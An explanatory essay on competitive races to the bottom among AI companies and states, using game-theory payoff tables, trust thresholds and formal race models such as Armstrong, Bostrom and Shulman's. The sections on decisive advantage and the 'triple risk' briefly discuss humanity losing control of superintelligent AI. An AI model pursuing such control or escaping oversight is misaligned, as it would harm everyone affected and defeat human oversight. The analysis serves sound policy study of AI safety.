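# Winner-takes-all digital markets, unequal power and the race to the bottom

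## Races to the bottom and winner-takes-all markets

In a race to the bottom, each rival lowers a standard because others have done so or because it expects them to. The standard may be a tax rate, a wage, a pollution limit or the amount of testing a company does before it releases a product. Digital technology may make such races more likely because many digital markets are winner-takes-all markets, in which a small lead brings most of the rewards. A firm that slows down to be careful in such a market may lose far more than a few weeks of sales.

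Microsoft and Google were in roughly this position in early 2023. A few months earlier, the San Francisco company OpenAI, which worked with Microsoft, had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that soon had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Microsoft and Google were preparing their own chatbots. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, describes objections from some of the staff who looked for possible harms at both companies. Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had warned in writing that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. Two reviewers at Google recommended blocking the release of its chatbot, Bard, because they thought it was not ready. Microsoft launched anyway in February, and Google followed about six weeks later. The Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email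 that whoever launched first in a new field would be the "long-term winner" simply for having started early, and that the difference was sometimes a matter of weeks.

Some employees wanted to wait, but it is less certain that the companies themselves did. Both said they had limited the first releases and built filters against harmful content. But Google had held back an earlier chatbot, Meena, in 2020 because it seemed too risky, and heads of AI companies have since said openly that they would prefer a slower pace. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that at the World Economic Forum's 2026 meeting in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei of the rival company Anthropic agreed. Amodei has also described the commercial risk of waiting alone. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations,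 he said that Anthropic had delayed its first model, Claude, by about six months just before ChatGPT appeared, partly from doubts about safety and partly to avoid starting a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences".

### Cooperation, defection and two games

Races to the bottom can be described using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Here, rivals cooperate when they keep to a level of safety or fairness that they would all prefer, and defect when they drop below it for an advantage. In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each has reason to defect. These terms come from a much older literature. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied them to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They stress that companies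 can cooperate on safety and still compete over everything else.

Suppose Firm A and Firm B each have a nearly finished product, and each must choose between testing it longer and shipping it now. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

The first game is the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B tests | B ships |
| --- | --- | --- |
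| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A ships | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by shipping. So A does better by shipping whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both ship and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone:

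| | B tests | B ships |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A ships | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that shipping while the other firm tests now brings 2 instead of 4, perhaps because rushed products often fail. A now does best to test if B tests, and to ship if B ships. Both firms testing and both firms shipping are therefore stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A believes that B will test with probability p, then testing brings A an average of 3p, while shipping brings 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Testing is better when p is above one half. This is A's trust threshold, the probability of B cooperating above which A does better by cooperating. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such threshold, because shipping brings 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is more than 3p however much A trusts B.

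The two games need different remedies. In the Stag Hunt, good evidence that B is testing may be enough, and an inspection or shared test results could provide it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same evidence doesn't help, and somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with fines, legal liability or customers who refuse to buy carelessly made products. Askell and colleagues point out that any solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve the Stag Hunt, but not the other way round.

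Rivals who interact repeatedly can punish a defection by defecting later, which makes defection less attractive and can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to a Stag Hunt. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-shot tables like these tend to be too pessimistic. But they caution that if AI progress is fast enough, the contest may be close to a one-shot game, because a firm that falls behind may never get the chance to retaliate.

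The AI race has been described as two different games, and the descriptions are compatible because companies and states have different things to lose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The signers cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, a "trust dilemma", a game with the structure of a Stag Hunt. It argues that the dangers of winning are so great that each state would rather cooperate if it could count on the other to do the same.

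Both tables leave out much of what makes real cases difficult. Companies can be cautious to different degrees. A company may defect unintentionally because it fails to foresee the effects of a small safety budget, and rivals may be unable to tell whether one of them has broken an agreement. Askell and colleagues list all of these as shortcomings of their analysis.

### Where the phrase comes from

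The history of the term "race to the bottom" begins with company law. In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Liggett v. Lee*, in which chain stores challenged a Florida law that charged higher licence fees to owners of several shops. In his dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis explained how American states had abandoned their old limits on the size and powers of corporations. New York, for example, had capped the capital of business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890. Smaller states that wanted the revenue from company charters then removed their safeguards, and New Jersey even let companies incorporate there to do all their business elsewhere. In 1892 the governor of New York approved a special charter for General Electric on the ground that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey.

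Brandeis thought the leading industrial states had given up the limits because they had concluded that it was futile for any one state to keep them alone, not because they had changed their minds about them. "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity", he wrote. Later writers often credit him with the phrase "race to the bottom", but it does not appear in the passage they cite. In 1974 the law professor William Cary took up the idea in a *Yale Law Journal* article about Delaware, by then a favourite home for American corporations, and argued for national standards of corporate governance. Scholars still dispute this account. Some think that competition between states has improved company law, and others doubt that the states compete much at all.

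A race to the bottom between firms, rather than states, begins when one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. This improves its expected position and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to make the same cut. Askell and colleagues observe that once all the companies have done so, they hold about the same positions as before but have riskier products.

A price war has the same structure. Each shop cuts its prices because the others have, and they all end up with lower profits and much the same share of customers. This is a collective action problem for the shops, but their customers gain from it, which is why competition law forbids companies to solve it by fixing prices. In a race to the bottom on safety, by contrast, customers may get a worse product without knowing it, and people who never bought the product may suffer too. Askell and colleagues give the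 example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. A company has little commercial reason to consider such harms unless a court or regulator makes it pay for them.

Some industries reward speed without ending up in such a race. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers' caution have raised the "bottom" in older industries to a level most people accept. On this explanation, AI is exposed because its "bottom" is still low and because buyers can seldom judge for themselves how safe a complex model is.

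### How a digital market tips

The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook popularised the idea of winner-take-all markets in the 1990s, but the pattern is older than computers. Before the railways, piano makers faced little competition from distant rivals. As rail transport spread, the leading makers grew and many smaller ones disappeared. Dwyer, Lera and Pentland (2019), in *Ordinal Tax To Sustain a Digital Economy*, treat digital services as the extreme case because they cost little or nothing to transport. They use a basic economic model to show that a market without transport costs is prone to monopoly.

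Cheap transport explains how one firm could serve everybody. Several other mechanisms help to explain why everybody might end up choosing the same firm.

High fixed costs and low copying costs give larger firms an advantage. Suppose a program costs $100 million to write and $1 to supply to each customer. A firm with 10 million customers breaks even at $11 each, while a firm with 1 million needs $101. The larger firm can charge $20 and make a good profit, but its rival would lose money at that price.

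Network effects occur when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A messaging service is of little use to someone whose friends all use another one, so newcomers join whichever service is already larger. Data can have a similar effect. A search company with more users has a fuller record of what people look for and which results they choose. Its engineers can use that record to improve the product, which attracts more users.

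Switching costs help preserve a lead that a company already has. Customers who have stored their files with one company, or learned to use its products, may stay even when a rival offers something slightly better. A leading company may also come to control something that others need to build their products or reach their customers, such as an app store or a cloud computing service. It can then charge rivals for access or favour its own products.

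A market tips when these effects are strong enough for a lead to grow by itself. A firm with 52% of sales this year may then reach 60% and later 80%, whereas without these effects it may slip to 48% next year.

Some of this clearly applies to AI models. *Neural Network Effects*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking that describes the market as of October 2024, put the cost of the main stage of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power that went into such models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years. Developers can spread the training cost over many uses, because the same model can help with copyediting, coding and medical diagnosis. The essay also warns that large technology companies could act as gatekeepers by limiting rivals' access to cloud computing or data, and it notes the close ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between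 Amazon and Anthropic.

Other parts of the comparison are less convincing. Running a model costs little compared with training it, but every answer uses some computing power, and according to INET, some observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their running costs. Network effects are weaker than in social media, since a chatbot's answer is about as useful to someone whether or not their friends use the same chatbot. Data from users may improve a model, and habit may keep people with the one they know, but it is hard to say how strong these effects are. People can try the same question on a rival's model in a minute, though moving a whole company's software to it takes longer.

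AI may also give market leaders an advantage that older digital markets lacked, because a company with the best model can use it to speed up work on the next one. If this feedback loop is strong, the leader could pull far ahead even where network effects are weak.

Being first may be worth less than Schillace supposed. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work which finds that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. INET counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which suggests that the market had not tipped towards one company. But the argument about safety does not depend on monopoly. Companies have a reason to cut corners on safety if first place is worth more than second and second more than third, a contest that Askell and colleagues describe as "winner takes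 more". They also have a reason to do so if the race has no end and they must keep working to stay ahead.

### Power gaps

The two firms are equals in both payoff tables, but real rivals rarely are. A power gap is a difference between actors in resources, outside options or the ability to punish one another.

The most visible part of unequal power is resources: money, staff, computing power and customers. In *Liggett v. Lee*, one of the chains that challenged the Florida law ran nearly 16,000 stores and competed with individual shopkeepers. A company that large can survive a mistake or a long price war that would put a small one out of business.

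An outside option is an actor's fallback if it does not reach an agreement. General Electric had a good one in 1892, because a New Jersey charter would have served it about as well as a New York charter, so New York gave way. The case also shows that size alone does not determine bargaining power. New Jersey was one of the "lesser states" in Brandeis's account, but it could gain revenue from loose rules, while New York stood to lose both revenue and control.

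Cooperation between rivals that deal with each other repeatedly depends on the threat of retaliation. For example, a start-up may rent computing power from a much larger company that also sells AI models. If the start-up breaks an understanding between them, the larger company can raise its prices or end the contract, but the start-up has little to threaten if the larger company breaks it.

### The argument in steps

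Put together, the argument runs:

1. In some markets, a small lead brings most of the rewards.
2. Testing and other safeguards take time and money, so a firm that keeps to a high standard risks losing the lead.
3. No firm can be sure that its rivals will keep to the same standard, and being the only careful one is the worst position to be in.
4. Each firm therefore has reason to lower its standard, and each cut gives the others a further reason to follow.
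5. Power gaps make the slide harder to stop, because weaker firms cannot punish a strong one that defects, and a strong firm with good outside options has less need of an agreement.
6. The firms end up in much the same order as before, with a lower standard, and part of the harm falls on people who had no say.
7. One firm's restraint cannot prevent this. Only a common rule, a limit that binds every rival at once, can do so reliably.

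Critics reject different parts of the argument that winner-takes-all markets cause a race to the bottom. Some hold that shared danger can restrain rivals, because winning by rushing is not worth much if a rushed system could ruin the winner along with everyone else. The rivals are then in a Stag Hunt, where each does best by cooperating if the others do too. Others hold that competition protects the public, since customers can leave a careless company and no single firm can dictate terms to them. A third group thinks a clear leader makes cooperation easier, because a company with no close rival can take its time.

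## Why high stakes and unequal power make trust harder

In the Stag Hunt above, Firm A was better off testing its product if it thought Firm B was more than 50% likely to test too. That trust threshold depends on the payoffs, and it can rise close to 100% when they favor cooperation less. Askell and colleagues give the clearest account of which payoffs do this. They ask what would make AI companies that would all prefer to be careful willing to act on that preference, without claiming that the companies are certain to defect.

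### Five factors

Take one company. Let *a* be its payoff when both sides cooperate, *b* its payoff when it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff when it defects alone and *d* its payoff when both defect. Let *p* be its own estimate of the probability that the other side will cooperate. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

| Factor | What it means for the company | Change |
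| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | It is more confident that the other side will cooperate | higher p |
| Shared upside | It expects more from mutual cooperation | higher a |
| Low exposure | It loses less if it cooperates alone | higher b |
| Low advantage | It gains less if it defects alone | lower c |
| Shared downside | It expects less from mutual defection | lower d |

Cooperation is more attractive when a race would go badly for everyone (the last row), because defecting then offers less protection against a rival that also defects.

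All five are expectations, which can be wrong. Someone who wants more cooperation can therefore change the facts, for instance by rewarding careful development, or correct a mistaken belief. One company's mistake can also affect the others. Suppose a firm underrates the dangers of a new system and so sees little risk in rushing it out. More cautious firms that notice this expect the firm to defect and expect more harm if it gets ahead, so they become less willing to cooperate even though they have made no mistake themselves.

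Customers and courts affect the same payoffs. Buyers who pay extra for safe products raise *a* and *b*, while buyers who pay less for unsafe ones lower *c* and *d*. The threat of a lawsuit lowers *c*.

Long before anyone applied a similar list to AI companies, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) used the same four payoffs, together with each side's expectation of the other, to explain arms races between states. Jervis thought the fear of exploitation, a low *b*, was the strongest force. A hunter who will starve without a meal today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Americans debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed mainly about this payoff. Opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters said that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

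### The trust threshold

Cooperating brings the company an average of pa + (1 − p)b, and defecting brings pc + (1 − p)d. Askell and colleagues count cooperation as rational when the first amount is larger. Rearranging the terms gives

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b)

The left side is what the company gains by cooperating with a cooperator instead of exploiting it, multiplied by the chance of meeting one. The right side is what it loses by cooperating with a defector, multiplied by the chance of that. If *a* exceeds *c* and *d* exceeds *b*, the two sides are equal at the trust threshold:

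p* = (d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c))

Both conditions matter. If *c* exceeds *a* while *d* still exceeds *b*, the company is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough to make cooperation its best choice. Jervis also discusses the game of Chicken, in which exploitation is tempting because *c* exceeds *a*, but mutual breakdown is the worst outcome, so *b* exceeds *d*. Trust then encourages exploitation, because a company that is sure its rival will give way can safely exploit it.

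The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's payoffs:

| Case | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Larger prize for defecting | 4 | 0 | 3.8 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Weaker side that betrayal would ruin | 4 | −4 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Stronger side that does well without a deal | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.78 |

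At the starting point, *d* − *b* is 2 and *a* − *c* is 1, so the threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67. In the second row, *a* − *c* shrinks to 0.2, which raises the threshold to 2 / 2.2, or about 0.91. In the last row, the stronger side does better in an open race than by defecting alone, which is odd if its rival threatens it at all. Setting *d* to 2.9 avoids this and still gives a threshold of 0.74.

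Trust becomes harder when the amount a company could lose by trusting a defector grows relative to what it would gain by not exploiting a cooperator. A winner-takes-all market increases that loss and reduces that gain. Raising all the stakes equally does not have this effect. If every payoff in the first row were ten times as large, the threshold would still be 0.67.

A bigger prize also obstructs cooperation differently from a bigger loss. However far *b* falls, the threshold stays below 1 (it is 0.99 when *b* is −100), so extremely good evidence that the other side will cooperate could in principle still be enough. But once *c* rises above 4, the company has no reason to cooperate even if it is certain that the other side will.

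### Two sides with different thresholds

For both sides to cooperate, each side's confidence in the other must pass its own threshold. Suppose the weaker side in the table, with a threshold of 0.86, faces the stronger side, with a threshold of 0.78. If each side's confidence in the other is 0.80, the stronger side is ready to cooperate but the weaker side is not. If the stronger side works this out, it loses that confidence and defects as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models states choosing between a race and a moratorium. The frontrunner and the laggard in that model also have separate thresholds, which depend partly on each one's chance of losing.

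Sometimes one side has no threshold. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an example that in effect combines the two payoff tables from the previous section. Firm A has the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, and Firm B has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A would test if B did, but B does better to ship whatever A does. A can see this, so it ships too. Both firms get 1 when they could have had 3, although only B was tempted to exploit the other.

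Power gaps affect the formula in several ways, and not all of them make trust harder. A company with large reserves may hardly suffer if a rival betrays it. If its *b* is 1.5 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stay at the starting point, its threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Jervis saw the same effect in Britain after the Napoleonic Wars. As an island with a stable government, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would already have been in grave danger by then, and its foreign minister Metternich claimed a right to intervene in neighbouring states.

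Trust becomes harder when the strong side is also comfortable without any agreement. Jervis wrote that such a state leaves others with "few hostages for its good behavior", so they grow nervous and arm themselves. He thought it was best for a state to be able to survive being cheated but to suffer badly over time if cooperation broke down. In the example, a stronger side with a *b* of 1.5 and a *d* of 3.5 is back at 0.67, because the two kinds of strength cancel out.

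The weaker side's threshold of 0.86 also assumes that it would do fairly well in an open race but very badly as the only careful company. That might be true of a start-up whose investors would leave after one late product, but not of a company that expects to lose an open race anyway. If that company's *d* is −3 and its *b* is −4, its threshold is only 0.5, because betrayal would make little difference to it.

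Such a company may want an agreement badly, which gives the stronger side another kind of power. Jervis points out that whoever can credibly threaten to end a valuable relationship can demand more from it, as Charles de Gaulle did when he threatened to break up the European Common Market. Unequal power may therefore lead to an agreement on the stronger side's terms rather than prevent one.

### The motive to gain control

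In an ordinary market, a company that defects alone may gain some extra sales. The prize could be far larger in a race to build superintelligence, because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else afterwards. That prospect raises *c* for the winner and lowers *b* for the loser. If *c* is 3.8 and *b* is −4, the threshold is 0.97. If the prize is worth more than mutual cooperation, no level of trust is high enough to make cooperating the better choice.

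Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of three dangers in a race between the United States and China: that a rival might win it, that it might cause a war, and that humanity might lose control of the resulting AI. The prospect of a decisive advantage makes all three worse. It gives ambitious governments a reason to hurry and could drive otherwise responsible ones to cut corners.

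A government with no wish to dominate anyone may still fear a rival that does. Rendall and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who draw a comparison with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". If officials regard falling behind as unacceptable, they might tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI. Some American officials already talk about the AI race in absolute terms. President Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI with general human abilities.

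The more a state stands to gain from winning a race, the harder it is to sustain an agreement not to race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model in which each side gets 1 for keeping an agreement and 0 for losing a race. Suppose winning is worth 10 and carries no risk of disaster. A state then gains by breaking the agreement if doing so gives it more than a 10% chance of winning.

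It is far from certain that such a prize exists. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under demanding conditions. It would have to increase military power suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it would have to defeat their nuclear deterrents. They add that rivals who expected such an advantage would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack its data centres before it was finished. Belief in a decisive advantage makes defection attractive, but it could therefore also make defection much more dangerous. Even a national victory might benefit few people, because whoever controlled the system would also gain unprecedented power at home.

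Some also doubt that a lead would last. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence, and that others think spies would soon erase any lead. Dasdan accepts that an actor who expects to win might prefer racing to mutual restraint, and so have no collective action problem to solve. But he argues that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that rivals can copy, steal or rediscover a winner's technology. He takes the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 as a sign that a lead can be less secure than it looks. He also argues that a disaster would harm the winner too, but concedes that this prospect restrains only actors who take the danger seriously.

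These objections weaken the case for racing, but they do not remove the effect on trust, because thresholds depend on what each side believes. A state that thinks its rival expects a decisive prize has reason to prepare for that rival to defect, even if it doubts the prize is real.

### How distrust feeds on itself

Each side's trust is a guess about the other side, which is guessing too. Jervis shows how this can go wrong among hunters who would all prefer to catch a stag together. If one hunter says he suspects another will run off after a rabbit, the others become more likely to think the speaker will defect. They are then more likely to defect themselves, which gives the speaker more reason to defect.

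Suppose again that the weaker company needs to be 86% confident that its rival will be careful, that the stronger one needs to be 78% confident, and that both start at 90%. A false rumour that the stronger company has shortened its tests lowers the weaker company's confidence to 80%, so it prepares to ship early. The stronger company sees these preparations, its own confidence falls to 50%, and it shortens its tests, which makes the rumour true. Both companies would have preferred to be careful.

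People can also fail to consider cooperation at all. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three possibilities: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. On those terms, Britain had to build. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of an AI race poses a similar problem. As of October 2026, they did not think China was obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States had not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it had repeatedly loosened its limits on exporting advanced chips to China. But if American leaders keep insisting that there is a race, China may feel compelled to join one, and a policy based on the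 wrong *p* could then make that *p* correct.

Trust can grow by the same process. Askell and colleagues point out that if one company demonstrably trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return. Companies can start this process by giving evidence of their plans and actions, and a little forgiveness can stop one error or misunderstanding from undoing it. Sharing safety research may also help. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods would be a similar sign of goodwill, and it would benefit even a country that did not trust the rival it shared them with, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI.

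A side can also make its rival less vulnerable. Jervis describes American analysts who argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both countries would benefit if the Soviets protected their missiles better. A side that fears betrayal less has a higher *b* and needs less trust. But that side also becomes harder to threaten, and may use its new safety to cause trouble.

Words alone are weaker evidence. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, at the Davos meeting where he favoured a slower pace, also said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. This suggests that *a* exceeds *c* for Google DeepMind, which would put the company in a Stag Hunt. But a company that planned to defect would have reason to say the same thing. Jervis even advises a state that wants cooperation to understate what it could gain by exploiting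 the other side.

Inspections can provide better evidence, but faster monitoring does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms with too little trust race until disaster strikes. Firms with moderate trust may stop together, but if each can learn sooner that its rival has stopped, each may be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

### Repeated dealings and a final advantage

Rivals can make the threat of retaliation more effective by splitting one large bargain into many small ones. Jervis explains that each side can then check the other's conduct at each step, and that a single betrayal brings little gain and does little harm compared with the value of continuing. For instance, two companies might agree to exchange results from one kind of safety test before they settle on a common release standard.

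Dasdan gives an exact condition for when this works in one simple arrangement, in which both sides cooperate until somebody detects a defection and then defect forever. In the letters used here, each side must satisfy

c − a ≤ q(a − d) × δ / (1 − δ)

where q is the chance that the other side detects a defection and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. The right side is the value of the cooperation that the cheat puts at risk.

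In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, *a* is 3, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1. If detection is certain, a δ of at least one third is enough to keep both firms honest. If a cheat has an even chance of escaping detection, δ must be at least one half. If a winner-takes-all market raises *c* from 4 to 20, δ must be at least 0.89 even with certain detection, so only a very patient firm will resist cheating.

A strong company may also have little to fear from retaliation, even though the weaker firm can still carry it out. If *d* is 2.8 for the strong company instead of 1, because it does almost as well without cooperation, it needs a δ of at least 0.83 even with the original prize of 4.

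A decisive final advantage removes this protection, because a rival that can no longer compete cannot retaliate. The expectation of a last round can also undo cooperation earlier. Suppose two firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma know that the contest will end after ten rounds. Neither has reason to cooperate in the tenth, so neither can discourage cheating in the ninth by promising to cooperate in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the firms don't know which round will be the last, as long as the end doesn't seem too near. If each firm thinks every round has a 50% chance of being the last, its δ can be no higher than one half.

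The advantage does not have to mean world domination. Askell and colleagues consider a company that suddenly has tools for cyber attack and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. It might be able to undermine competitors or seize resources before customers had judged its product and before a court could hold it responsible for any harm.

### What the argument assumes

Askell and colleagues present this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not as a prediction. They leave open whether AI development will become a collective action problem and how bad it would be. They assume that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage. If that advantage is small, *c* may be well below *a*, in which case modest trust is enough.

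They also doubt that the race has a finish line. In an endless race, companies would keep facing each other, so the threat of retaliation would remain. The case for a single decisive victory was speculative when they wrote in 2019, and the most extreme thresholds in this section depend on it.

Askell and colleagues believe that the people who run AI companies and work in them care about what their products do as well as about profit, and that this mostly favours caution. For most of the analysis, though, they assume that companies care only about profit, which is useful for studying a bad case. They warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that expects its rivals to care only about money has less reason to trust them.

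Finally, the two-by-two tables leave out degrees of cooperation. A company that promised twelve weeks of testing might do eleven. Small departures like this limit what either side can gain or lose, which should make trust easier, but a series of small cuts can add up to a large one. In formal race models, each company chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning.

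## How rivals trade safety for speed in formal models

In formal race models, how much safety rivals give up depends heavily on assumptions about the prize and about who suffers in a disaster.

### The original race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published in *AI & Society* in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 1.2 that takes every precaution scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.5, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

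A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If n teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, because the AI would work with probability s in either case and the team prefers its own success by e. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

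se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Either way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and µ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the winner has an even chance of causing a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, with each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

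The formula also shows why the race is safer when teams differ more in skill. If µ is large, the teams tend to be far apart, so a small cut in safety seldom changes who wins. If µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and the teams take almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then change what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks because they are further behind. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, ∆. To catch up, the second team would have to lower its safety to s − ∆. This isn't worthwhile if s − ∆ is no more than s(1 − e), which is what it gets if the leader wins. The leader can therefore set its safety level at ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1. If the top two teams know they are almost equally capable, they will take hardly any precautions.

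Putting µ = 2 into the formulas for the three cases gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more enmity and more teams both generally increase the danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill set at µ = 4 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

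More surprisingly, ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that knows nothing has to treat itself as average. With more information, weak teams learn that they need to gamble, and close rivals learn that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Full information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and it would be rash to conclude from the model that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

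The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to this assumption in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and add an element of luck, so that a better score only improves the odds. Teams that learn they are far apart then compete less, while teams that learn they are close compete more. The second effect is stronger when a tiny lead decides the race, but the first becomes stronger as luck matters more, and public information is then often safer than private information.

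Emery and colleagues also doubt that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness adds to the danger, the race is even riskier, partly because teams that are behind neglect safety the most and partly because each team can rely on the others' precautions. The findings on enmity hold under both changes.

### More firms with the same resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a careful team loses speed but never runs short of money or staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms with limited resources racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. When the same total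 resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is smaller than a critical size. Firms race even when the market is larger and achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so if other firms are racing, it may as well try to win.

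A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose the firm that builds AGI gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 20 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. A firm that stands aside while another builds AGI under the same conditions can expect −0.4 × 20, or −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if another firm will otherwise build it, each does better by building it first.

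This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the dangers of AI and ask for regulation, yet still spend billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that their calls for regulation may be self-interested, since a rule that binds the whole industry relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner on average, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra money or computing power may make development safer because firms can put some of it into safety. Restricting access to chips could therefore backfire in a concentrated market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public AI project can each help, but only in some circumstances.

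I expect most economists would question the assumption of a fixed pool of resources, because a new company often brings its own investors and buys its own chips.

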